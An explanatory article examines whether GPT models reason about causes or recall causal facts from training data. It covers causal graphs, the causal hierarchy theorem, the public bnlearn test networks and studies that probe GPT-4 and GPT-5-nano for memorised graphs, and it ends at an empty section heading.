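# Do GPT models reason about causes or repeat causal knowledge from their training data?

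## Causal knowledge, causal reasoning and the public test networks

GPT models are OpenAI's large language models, programs trained on a vast quantity of text to predict how a text continues. They answer many questions about cause and effect correctly, and researchers disagree about why. A model might derive the answer from the information in the question or repeat a causal fact from its training text, and the correct answer would look the same in both cases.

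Asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, a model can answer yes because the statement appears in many documents. It can also answer from data and assumptions that someone supplies, without relying on anything it has read about tobacco. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the same contrast with altitude and temperature. A person can conclude that altitude lowers temperature by fitting a model to measurements from cities and mountain ranges, or can look it up in Wikipedia, which language models train on.

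Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, use invented numbers to work out how much smoking raises the risk of cancer. In their data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. That gap alone doesn't show that smoking causes cancer, because a hidden factor (a gene, a stressful job) might make people more likely both to smoke and to fall ill. So they add a measurement, tar in the lungs, and two assumptions: smoking affects cancer only through tar, and the hidden factor has no direct effect on tar. Smoking raises the chance of tar from 5% to 59%. Tar raises the chance of cancer from 23% to 76%, after averaging over smokers and non-smokers in their population proportions to remove the hidden factor's influence. If everyone were made to smoke, the cancer rate would be 0.59 × 76% + 0.41 × 23%, or about 54%. If nobody smoked, it would be about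 25%. Smoking still causes cancer in this example, but the effect is smaller than the raw gap suggested.

The answer changes with the numbers. If smokers and non-smokers had tar equally often, the same calculation would give no effect, however large the raw difference in cancer rates. If smokers had tar less often, it would show that smoking protects them. The assumptions matter just as much. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes two objections from the statistician David Freedman, that the gene might also influence tar and that smoking might cause cancer by some route other than tar. Either would invalidate the result. A model that infers has to adjust its answer to all these changes, while one that only recalls will keep answering that smoking causes cancer.

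### Graphs, equations and the ladder of causation

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. The graph for the tar argument is smoking → tar → lung cancer, plus a hidden factor with arrows to both smoking and lung cancer. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable does not directly cause another. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If tar were removed, the graph would have an arrow from smoking to lung cancer.

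*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual terms. A direct cause is a parent of its effect. A mediator lies between a cause and its effect, as tar does between smoking and cancer. A common cause of two variables is a confounder, and a common effect of two variables is a collider. Confounders are well known for making correlation look like causation. For example, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who do not, but only because smokers tend to carry matches (*Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty*, 2015).

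A causal graph doesn't specify how much one variable changes another, or whether it raises or lowers it. A structural causal model (SCM) adds this information with an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and chance. Zečević and colleagues use the example of the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption, X, and its Nobel laureates per head, Y. In one SCM, chocolate consumption affects the number of laureates: Y = 2X + chance. In another, national wealth, W, causes both: X = W + chance and Y = 2W + chance. Both SCMs produce a correlation, but if a government hands out chocolate, the number of laureates rises in the first and doesn't change in the second.

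The do-operator is the notation for such an intervention. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x, which amounts to deleting every arrow that points into X. In the tar example these are the 68% and the 54%. When one observed confounder Z accounts for all the confounding between X and Y, the effect follows from a short formula:

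P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

The formula computes the probability of Y separately for each value of Z, then averages the results, weighting each by the proportion of the population with that value of Z. In the matches example, this means comparing people who carry matches with people who don't, first among smokers and then among non-smokers. The difference disappears in both groups, so carrying matches has no estimated effect.

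In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which he and others call the ladder of causation. Association concerns what one observes, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if one acts, such as by banning cigarettes. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different, such as if I had not smoked for the past two years. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. However many observations one has, one still needs an experiment or some causal assumptions to determine what an intervention would do. Counterfactuals about a particular person generally also require the equations that relate causes to effects, or at least some of their properties.

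### The bnlearn networks

Causal discovery is the task of working out the graph over a set of variables from data, knowledge or both. To test a method, researchers need graphs whose arrows they already know. Many get them from bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, which accompanies a package for the statistical language R and offers dozens of reference networks for free download. A Bayesian network is a graph with a probability table for each node given its parents, so anyone can generate as much artificial data from it as they like. Five of these networks appear often in work on language models.

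| Network | Nodes | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 |
| Child | 20 | 25 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 |

Asia is the most popular public test network. The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published it in 1988 as a toy example of medical diagnosis, and bnlearn's *Asia (synthetic) data set by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* gives its whole structure in one line of code. The network has eight arrows. Two nodes, smoking and a visit to Asia, have no causes. The visit points to tuberculosis, and smoking points to lung cancer and bronchitis. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both point to a node named "either", which is true when the patient has at least one of the two diseases. "Either" points to the chest X-ray and to dyspnoea (shortness of breath), and bronchitis also points to dyspnoea.

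The network includes the node "either" because an X-ray cannot distinguish the two diseases, but nothing separate in the patient's body corresponds to it. The node's parents fully determine its value, and according to bnlearn, this is why standard learning algorithms cannot recover the true structure from data.

Other arrows, and some missing ones, also reflect the choices of whoever drew the graph. Patel, Patel and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) that several weaker models add an arrow from smoking straight to dyspnoea. Smoking does make people breathless, but in the Asia network it does so through the diseases, so the arrow counts as an error. Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, has no causal link from a kinked breathing tube to a pulmonary shunt, though *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that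 one could reasonably expect an indirect link. A model that left out the link might have seen the graph, but a single omission is weak evidence of this because most pairs of nodes have no arrow.

*CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions several good reasons to test language models on these graphs. The answers are vetted, the graphs vary in size and density, and language models can be compared with the statistical algorithms that researchers had run on the same networks for years. The practice spread quickly. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 on Asia and Child, and *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery* (2024), which used smaller open models, calls Asia, Child and Insurance classic benchmarks.

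A statistical algorithm works from columns of numbers and can ignore their names, but a language model is usually given the names. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tabulate 24 earlier studies and classify 17 of them as giving the model only variable names. Just one supplied observed data. A prompt that lists "smoking", "bronchitis" and "dyspnoea" and asks for the causal arrows between them contains almost nothing to infer from, so the model's correct answers must come mainly from knowledge it gained in training. A high score on such a test is therefore little evidence of inference, even if the graph itself was not in the training data.

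GPT models have very probably seen the public test networks in their training data. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, argue that graphs dating from the 1990s are likely to be in the training text, and they report that GPT-4 can recite several of the smaller ones. The graphs were online well before any GPT model existed, and because they are famous, they have been copied into many papers, manuals and software packages. For example, a public code repository at GeneNetwork lists the arrows of the Asia network with full node names, such as "TBorCancer" for "either".

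Researchers who use the networks now often add a warning. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) keeps them for comparison with older work but does not treat them as its main evidence of generalisation. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) adds a less exposed graph about Alzheimer's disease. But Patel and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still ran every experiment on the Asia network.

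### Four routes to a right answer

A model that correctly reports an arrow from smoking to bronchitis in the Asia network may be reproducing it from a copy of the graph in its training text. If so, the correct answer is not evidence of how well the model would do on an unpublished graph.

The model may instead be recalling ordinary domain knowledge. Medical writing often links smoking to bronchitis, so the model could give the same answer if Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter had never drawn their graph. Such recall is useful, although it is not inference. As Srivastava and colleagues point out, most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, and a model that only remembers facts can still save a scientist some work by filling in the arrows among the familiar ones.

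A shortcut is a surface pattern in the questions that predicts the answer. If a test always named the cause before the effect, a model could score perfectly by picking whichever came first as the cause. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commonsense test. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can pick the correct option, "populated areas", from word association alone.

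The remaining way for the model to answer is to infer the causal arrow from the data, correlations or assumptions it is given, so that its answer changes correctly when they change.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the context, from "level-2" reasoning, which deduces causal knowledge, including new knowledge. Level 1 covers both recitation and domain knowledge, which are worth separating because only domain knowledge is useful outside the test. A model can also combine recall and deduction. For example, it might remember that smoking leaves tar and that tar causes cancer, and deduce that smoking causes cancer. A test that looks only at the final answer will not detect that deduction.

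### Scoring a predicted graph

Papers in this literature often report two scores, F1 and the structural Hamming distance (SHD). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted arrows that are true, and recall, which here means the share of true arrows that the model predicted. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. SHD is the smallest number of arrow additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the predicted graph into the true one, so 0 is perfect.

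Suppose the true graph has three arrows: smoking → tar → cancer → X-ray.

| Predicted arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking → tar, tar → cancer, X-ray → cancer | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| smoking → tar, tar → cancer, smoking → X-ray | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| all three true arrows, plus smoking → cancer and tar → X-ray | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 | 2 |

The top two answers have the same F1, but SHD penalizes the misplaced arrow more, because fixing it takes a deletion and an addition, while fixing the backward arrow takes a single reversal. The bottom answer gets the highest F1 of the three by drawing too many arrows, a tendency that Patel and colleagues observed in most of the models they tested. SHD also depends on the size of the graph, so a model that predicts no arrows scores 8 on Asia and 46 on Alarm. Neither score measures how a model produced its graph, so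 a graph copied from bnlearn's documentation earns an F1 of 1 and an SHD of 0.

### The GPT models and their training data

The tests span several generations of models. Jin and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. *CausalBN-Bench* covers GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which came out in early 2023, and GPT-4-Turbo, which followed late that year. The GPT-5 series began in August 2025 and includes the small GPT-5-nano as well as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6.

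OpenAI has not released the training text of any of these models, so outsiders cannot search it for the Asia graph. They do, however, often know the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. Chi and colleagues give September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A cutoff can rule out training on text published later, but it does not establish whether older text was in the training data (contamination) or whether the model can reproduce it (memorisation). Srivastava and colleagues stress that contamination does not guarantee memorisation, which depends on factors such as the size of the model and how often the text occurs.

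## The theoretical case that language models only repeat causal facts

Zečević and colleagues argue that a system that learns from text can only answer causal questions by repeating what people have written, and they call language models "causal parrots". Their argument starts from a theorem about the limits of what can be learned from observation, so it doesn't require searching OpenAI's training text, which outsiders can't do.

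### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that for almost any SCM, there is another that agrees with it on everything at one level of the ladder of causation but disagrees at the level above. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between observation and intervention, there are no exceptions.

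They illustrate this with a medical treatment and two fair coins. In the first case, coin 1 decides whether a patient gets the treatment and coin 2 decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second case, patients get the treatment when the coins match, and recover if coin 1 lands heads. The treatment would also cure anyone with tails on coin 1 and heads on coin 2, but those patients never get it because their coins don't match. The hospital records look the same in both cases, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of treated or untreated and recovered or not. But if a doctor treated everyone, half would recover in the first case and three quarters in the second.

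Neither more records nor a faster computer would help. But Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't rule out causal inference in general. Someone who has the records and knows the causal graph can often calculate the effect of an intervention, as in the tar example.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) concludes from the theorem that language models are limited to association, the first level. It argues that a model trained only on passive, level-one text cannot perform genuine interventions or counterfactual reasoning, and that its apparent successes mimic the way people talk about causes. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that text belongs to level one.

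### Causal statements as data

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models can get around the theorem, because it allows causal conclusions from causal assumptions and text is full of such assumptions. "Altitude lowers temperature" is a causal claim, but it is also a string of words that a model can observe like any other. Questions about altitude and temperature tend to occur alongside correct statements about them, because both reflect the same physical facts. A model can learn that correlation without measuring any temperatures. Tiehen similarly argues in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* that even if causes are unobservable, a model can observe the word "cause" in its training text just as it can observe the word "red".

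To formalise the idea, Zečević and colleagues define a meta SCM. One SCM is "meta" to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. The variables of a meta SCM can be facts about causes or whole causal graphs.

Their example again uses chocolate and Nobel prizes, but every quantity is now either high or low. Three fair coins decide a country's wealth, its taste for chocolate and its talent for science (the last two labels are only for illustration). A country eats a lot of chocolate if the coins for wealth and taste both land heads, and it has many laureates if the coins for wealth and talent both land heads.

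| Probability of many laureates | Which coins are still uncertain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In any country | wealth and science | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| In a country observed to eat a lot of chocolate | science only, since the country must be wealthy | 1/2 |
| In a country made to eat a lot of chocolate | wealth and science | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

Someone who took the observed 1/2 for the effect of chocolate would conclude that a chocolate subsidy doubles a country's chances. The meta SCM prevents this mistake. It has a single variable, W, whose value is the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates, stored as a grid with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 for each missing one:

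| From \ to | Chocolate | Laureates | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laureates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wealth | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entry from chocolate to laureates is 0. Chocolate has no arrow to wealth either, so it has no indirect route to the laureates. The stored graph therefore shows, without an experiment, that forcing people to eat chocolate leaves the probability at its overall value of 1/4.

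However, the number 1/4 isn't stored in W. Getting it takes a small inference, which combines the graph with the overall proportion of countries that have many laureates and applies the rule that an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it. A different graph would have led to a different answer. A model could also skip the inference by remembering the sentence "chocolate does not cause Nobel prizes". The example shows that causal knowledge can reach a model through text, but not whether the model reasons with that knowledge or repeats it.

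### Could evidence refute the conjecture?

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. They write this as f(Q) = A ⇔ f(Q) minimises training error, where f is the language model, Q is the causal question and A is the answer available from the meta SCM.

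By their own account, a proof would have to do three things:

- identify the meta SCM that generated the causal facts in the training data;
- show that those facts are the answers with the lowest training error;
- show that language models do give those facts as answers.

They call the first two "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult" to check, so their experiments on GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models address only the last. But a model that worked out its answers would also give correct causal facts, so correct answers do little to support the conjecture over its rival.

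Whether anything could refute the conjecture depends on what "the fact" means. If it means the particular causal relation in the question, a researcher could test the conjecture by inventing some variables, telling the model how they are related, then changing the relations and checking whether the answers change correctly. A model that did this reliably could not be repeating facts about those variables, because its training data would contain none.

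If general rules also count as facts, the conjecture is much easier to defend but much less interesting. The rule "If A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" is surely somewhere in the training text, so a defender could attribute a correct answer about invented variables to it. But applying a general rule to a new case is inference, so on this reading the conjecture no longer denies that language models can infer.

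Zečević and colleagues take the models' many wrong answers as a sign that the models are weak parrots of causal facts. When GPT-4 correctly answered all their questions about abstract causal chains, they suggested that the questions might have been in its training data, though they called this speculative. They may be right, but their theory needs a stricter test because it can explain both wrong and right answers.

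Pearl has made a more testable claim. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, he conceded that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" when the data are text, because text can contain information from the higher levels. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if one soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the other soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl nonetheless held that ChatGPT had no causal model, and predicted that it would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

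### Does word order limit causal reasoning?

Chi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the way language models produce text. They distinguish retrieving causal knowledge (level 1) from deducing it (level 2), and argue that current models are confined to level 1. These levels draw on the book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and are separate from those of Pearl's ladder. Level 1 is faster, and they think an ideal system would switch between the two. Their study covers only questions about a single cause and a single effect, so the tar argument, which has a mediator, would fall outside it.

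A GPT model is autoregressive: it estimates the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chi and colleagues argue that the order of words often differs from the order of causes. For example, in "I learned a programming language at home because rain had closed the school," the last step in the causal chain comes first. They expect an autoregressive model to misread unfamiliar text of this kind, and to choose a common continuation even when it contradicts the context. They concede that a model may have seen the same events described in many ways, and so still get the causes right.

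They are right about word order, but it doesn't follow that the model can't reason about causes. The probability of any text can be written as a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This is a rule of probability that holds for every text, and it doesn't assume that earlier words cause later ones. It also doesn't specify how a model calculates each factor. Before a model writes the first word of its answer, it can use the whole question, including any causes mentioned after their effects. The order of the output can also differ from the order of the calculation behind it. For example, a pocket calculator shows the answer to 999 + 1 with the leading 1 on the left, although that digit depends on a carry that starts on the right.

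A more serious constraint is that a standard GPT-style network does a limited amount of calculation per word, so it may not finish a long derivation before it starts to answer. Newer models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, the "chains of thought" described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

A limit is more likely to come from how the models are trained. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, on artificial data from a fixed causal graph. Each training example lists some of the variables with their values, and noise flips the sign of a value with a set probability, such as 10%. The network must predict each value from what comes before it. For one variable in each example, the direct causes always come before it, but when the order is otherwise random, some of its effects do too. Those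 effects give clues about whether noise flipped the value. Arpit proves that the best predictor uses these clues, which lowers its training error but makes it worse at predicting the value that the causes alone would produce.

Even when causes were listed before effects, the networks still failed to rely only on direct causes. Arpit's remedy keeps left-to-right prediction but changes the training examples and the objective. This is good evidence that ordinary next-word training can lead networks to rely on variables other than direct causes, but his main setting uses lists of values. Text also contains questions about interventions followed by their answers, and predicting those answers well means predicting the intervention's effects correctly.

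### Learning methods from text

People also write about experiments and explain how they drew their conclusions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. They asked whether a system could learn to experiment from records alone.

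Researchers trained a network to imitate an expert who changed each of five variables in turn, observed the results, and used them to raise a chosen variable. In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the network could carry out its own experiments. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched strategies based on simple rules or correlations. It could not have been repeating the fact that D affects E, because that was false throughout its training.

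Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on puzzles where a hidden feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward. The prompt included four solved puzzles covering two of the three features. Chinchilla could then solve puzzles about the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had chosen examples that led to good performance. Both systems could also experiment during the test, which a model answering a written question usually can't do. The results are therefore evidence that a method of experimenting can carry over to new cases, but weaker evidence about how models handle exam-style causal questions.

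In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) generated all 59,049 structural causal models (SCMs) of a simple type, with four variables and ten weights that could each be −1, 0 or 1. They then trained a GPT-style network to predict the next symbol in two kinds of text about the models. "Data" strings gave noisy measurements, often after an intervention, and "inference" strings gave the correct answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the SCMs, the training text included only data strings.

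It answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 almost perfectly. Its estimates of the average value were off by 0.016 on average, against 2.237 for a baseline that always guessed the overall average. The researchers could also partly read the SCM's weights from the network's internal activity. In one example, they altered that activity so that it represented a weight of 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to match the altered SCM. This suggests that the network used its internal copy of the SCM to work out its answers.

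The result refutes the general claim that training a model to predict the next word can only teach it to recite. It doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, since the training text included the results of interventions and worked answers about other SCMs of the same simple type. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything similar, because web text is far messier than these strings and many of its causal claims are false.

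*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) gives some idea of when such abilities might develop. It found that varied training data, deeper networks and self-attention were important for answering counterfactual questions from examples in the prompt. Self-attention is the mechanism that lets a network relate different parts of its input.

Several researchers have tried to extract causal graphs from networks that predict sequences. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, propose doing this by interpreting attention causally. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, argue that next-word training implicitly teaches a network which variables become uninformative about each other once others are known. They use this to find causes in streams of events, such as vehicle faults. *Transformer Is Inherently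 a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that such graphs become more accurate with more, and more varied, data.

These methods still need assumptions to infer causes from associations. Event data also have an advantage over ordinary prose, because a fault that comes later in the log did not cause an earlier one. Chi and colleagues' point about word order does matter here, because a graph of which words help predict others is not a graph of the things those words describe.

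The philosopher of science Pietsch (2026) is more optimistic in *Words as Difference Makers*. He compares next-word training to the experimental method, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time to see what makes a difference. A model trains on a vast body of text containing similar passages that differ in a few words, and it learns which differences change what comes next. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an experimenter chooses what to vary and holds the rest fixed, while a model learns from whatever variation the text happens to contain. Arpit's networks also learned what made a difference to the next value, and that led them to use effects as well as causes.

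### What new mathematical proofs imply

The word "parrot" also suggests a broader claim, that language models can only repeat or recombine what people have already written. A recent mathematical result refutes this claim. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity*. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. An OpenAI model found one whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than exponential growth (Aaronson, 2026). Nobody had discovered this algorithm before, so the model can't have recited it.

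The proof makes it harder to believe that language models are incapable of causal inference. Calculating the effect of an intervention from a given causal graph and the relevant probabilities is a mathematical problem, and often a far easier one than proving a new theorem. But the proof doesn't show how GPT-3 or GPT-4 answered their test questions. Reasoning models also get special training, so their achievements don't establish what next-word prediction can do by itself.

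A model that can derive an answer may still recall it when that is easier. Mathematical skill also can't make up for missing causal information. Given only the hospital records from the two-coin example, even an expert mathematician couldn't work out whether the treatment helps, and nor could a language model.

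## Asking the model to recite the test networks

OpenAI keeps its training text private, but anyone can ask a GPT model to recite a test network and compare the answer with the original. In this kind of prompt, called a recall probe, the researcher names a dataset or graph, sometimes supplies part of it, and asks for the rest. If the model fills in details that nobody could work out from the prompt, those details were almost certainly in its training data.

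Researchers had already used this method on tables of data. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 some rows of well-known datasets and asked them to continue. One of their tests scores only the first token (a word, a number, or a fragment of either) of the next row. On a diabetes dataset, GPT-4 got this token right 38% of the time and GPT-3.5 17%. The best ordinary predictor, which had no memory of the dataset, got it right 25% of the time, so only GPT-4 did better than guessing could. Another paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), shows why this comparison is needed. A model correctly completed a whole row of a dataset called FICO, but the row was just the number −9 repeated, and the dataset contains many identical rows.

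A model can get much more of a causal graph right by guessing, so interpreting each probe requires estimating how much of the recited graph could have come from domain knowledge.

### GPT-4 and the bnlearn networks

Srivastava and colleagues wrote three prompts for GPT-4, each of which named the bnlearn dataset. The first supplied some of the nodes and asked for the others. The second supplied all the nodes and some of the arrows, and asked for the remaining arrows. The third supplied some of the nodes with the arrows between them, and asked for everything else. The share supplied was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, picked at random from the graph. These are some of the F1 scores from the first two prompts:

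| Network | Nodes, from the name alone | Nodes, given 25% of them | Arrows, given all nodes | Arrows, given all nodes and 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores for arrows in the three small networks are fairly weak evidence of memorisation by themselves, though Srivastava and colleagues put some weight on them. A prompt that lists all the nodes and no arrows is an ordinary causal discovery question that also names the dataset. The Cancer network has five nodes: pollution, smoking, lung cancer, X-ray and dyspnoea. A doctor who had never heard of bnlearn would probably draw its four arrows correctly.

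The scores from the name alone are harder to attribute to guessing. Earthquake is a textbook example in which a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may then phone the owner. Given only the name, GPT-4 listed every node and arrow in response to the third prompt. It is unlikely to have guessed John and Mary from the word "earthquake". It also named all 20 nodes of Child and all 37 of Alarm, some of which are abbreviations that even a specialist would be unlikely to choose.

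On these two larger networks, however, GPT-4 found at most slightly more than half of the arrows, even when given the full list of nodes. It seems to have memorised the variables' names much better than the connections between them. This matters for contamination because a model can recognise a test dataset without knowing the answers.

Srivastava and colleagues also ran the probes on four graphs from recent research papers. Given all the nodes, GPT-4 scored 0.00 on all four, though with a different prompt it got some arrows right on three of them. So it apparently didn't fall back on domain knowledge when the probe failed to trigger recall, which makes recall a more likely explanation for its perfect score on Asia.

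Some of the scores are erratic and fall when the prompt gives the model more of the graph, although one would expect that to help. GPT-4 named all twenty nodes of Child when given only the network's name, but scored 0.11 when the prompt listed five and it had to name the other fifteen. Since it had already named those fifteen, missing knowledge can't explain the low score. Neither can repeating the full list, which would have scored 0.86 (a precision of 15/20 and a recall of 1). On Alarm, its score for arrows fell from 0.49 to 0.00 as the prompt supplied more of them. It would score zero there if it copied the arrows from the prompt or answered in the wrong format.

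The prompt's wording also affected the scores. With 0% of the graph supplied, the first and third prompts both give only the network's name. But GPT-4's F1 for the nodes of Asia was 0.75 with the first prompt and 0.25 with the third, while for Earthquake it was 0.60 with the first and 1.00 with the third. A low score on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't remember a network.

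### Alarm's nodes without its arrows

An older test shows in more detail what GPT-4 knew about Alarm. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) wanted to use networks that the models had not seen, so they first checked twelve candidates. Their first prompt cited the paper that introduced the network, with a web address if there was one, and asked for the nodes; their second asked for the arrows. They gave both prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and matched the nodes the models listed to the real ones by hand.

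GPT-4 produced 86% of the nodes in the Alarm network and 52% of those in Insurance, mostly under bnlearn's names. GPT-3.5 produced only 24% of Alarm's nodes, but also under bnlearn's names. Babakov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had very likely learned both networks in training and that GPT-3.5 had learned Alarm, and they dropped both networks from their experiments.

The exact names mattered because a model can guess some nodes from a paper's title. GPT-3.5 also produced 24% of the nodes of a network about sudden infant death, but the researchers attributed those matches to the paper's title, which reveals the subject. Llama 2 guessed wrongly from a title when it took Alarm for a system that monitors a chemical plant and invented nodes for valves, pumps and steam.

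Babakov and colleagues also asked the models about two papers that don't exist. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 listed nodes for them just as they had for the real ones. GPT-4 replied that one of them, about road construction in freezing weather, did not seem to exist, and labelled its list of nodes as hypothetical. This control shows that a long, plausible list is not evidence that a model has memorized a paper if the model also writes such lists for papers that don't exist.

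GPT-4 listed the arrows of the Alarm network much less accurately than its nodes. It correctly stated that the network has 46 arrows, but four of the 46 it listed were repeats. Its answer had a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 60 from the true graph, which is worse than the 46 that a graph with no arrows would get.

The published transcript suggests that, from the 18th arrow to the 40th, GPT-4 went down its own list of nodes and drew an arrow from each one to the next. In the resulting network, a heart-rate reading causes insufficient anaesthesia, which affects the level of carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. A few of the arrows are correct, probably because the list happened to put some causes just before their effects. The arrows also form a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain.

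Babakov and colleagues thought the F-score of 0.63 for this graph made contamination more likely. But they averaged the score for arrows with the score for missing arrows, which is close to 1 for almost any answer because most pairs of nodes in Alarm have no arrow. The F1 for the arrows alone must have been about 0.3. GPT-4 had clearly seen Alarm, and dropping the network was a sensible precaution, but GPT-4 remembered it so badly that it could hardly have got a high score by reciting it.

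### How scoring can hide recall

The opposite can happen as well, when a model recites a graph almost perfectly and gets a poor score. Tench and Demeester, in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery*, asked GPT-5-nano for the structure of the "ASIA" network as a list of arrows. They gave it no nodes, and told it to do its best even if it didn't think it had memorised the network. It returned eight arrows:

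| GPT-5-nano's arrow | Path in the Asia network |
|---|---|
| visit to Asia → tuberculosis | the same |
| smoking → lung cancer | the same |
| smoking → bronchitis | the same |
| bronchitis → dyspnoea | the same |
| tuberculosis → X-ray | tuberculosis → either → X-ray |
| tuberculosis → dyspnoea | tuberculosis → either → dyspnoea |
| lung cancer → X-ray | lung cancer → either → X-ray |
| lung cancer → dyspnoea | lung cancer → either → dyspnoea |

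The true graph also has eight arrows, and four of them are on this list. Precision and recall are both 4/8, so F1 is 0.5. The SHD is 8, because correcting the list takes four deletions and four additions. An empty list, which requires no knowledge of the network, would also have an SHD of 8.

But GPT-5-nano's list exactly matches the true graph with the node "either" removed and its two causes joined directly to its two effects. Leaving out that node loses very little, because it only combines its two causes. Tench and Demeester call the answer almost perfect and take it as a sign of a high degree of memorisation.

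The model surely knew the network, since the name "Asia" alone doesn't suggest a chest X-ray. It is less certain that the model remembered each arrow, because once it had recalled the seven variables, it could have filled in most of the arrows from medical knowledge. One small sign that it remembered them is that it left out a direct arrow from smoking to dyspnoea, which several weaker models in the study by Patel and colleagues had added.

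GPT-4's F1 for the arrows of Alarm is 0.49, almost the same as this 0.5, although GPT-4 had the full list of nodes and still missed many real connections. Anyone running a recall probe therefore has to read the answers as well as score them. It would also help to score a graph like Asia a second time without the nodes that only combine others.

### Arguments that the models have not memorised the graphs

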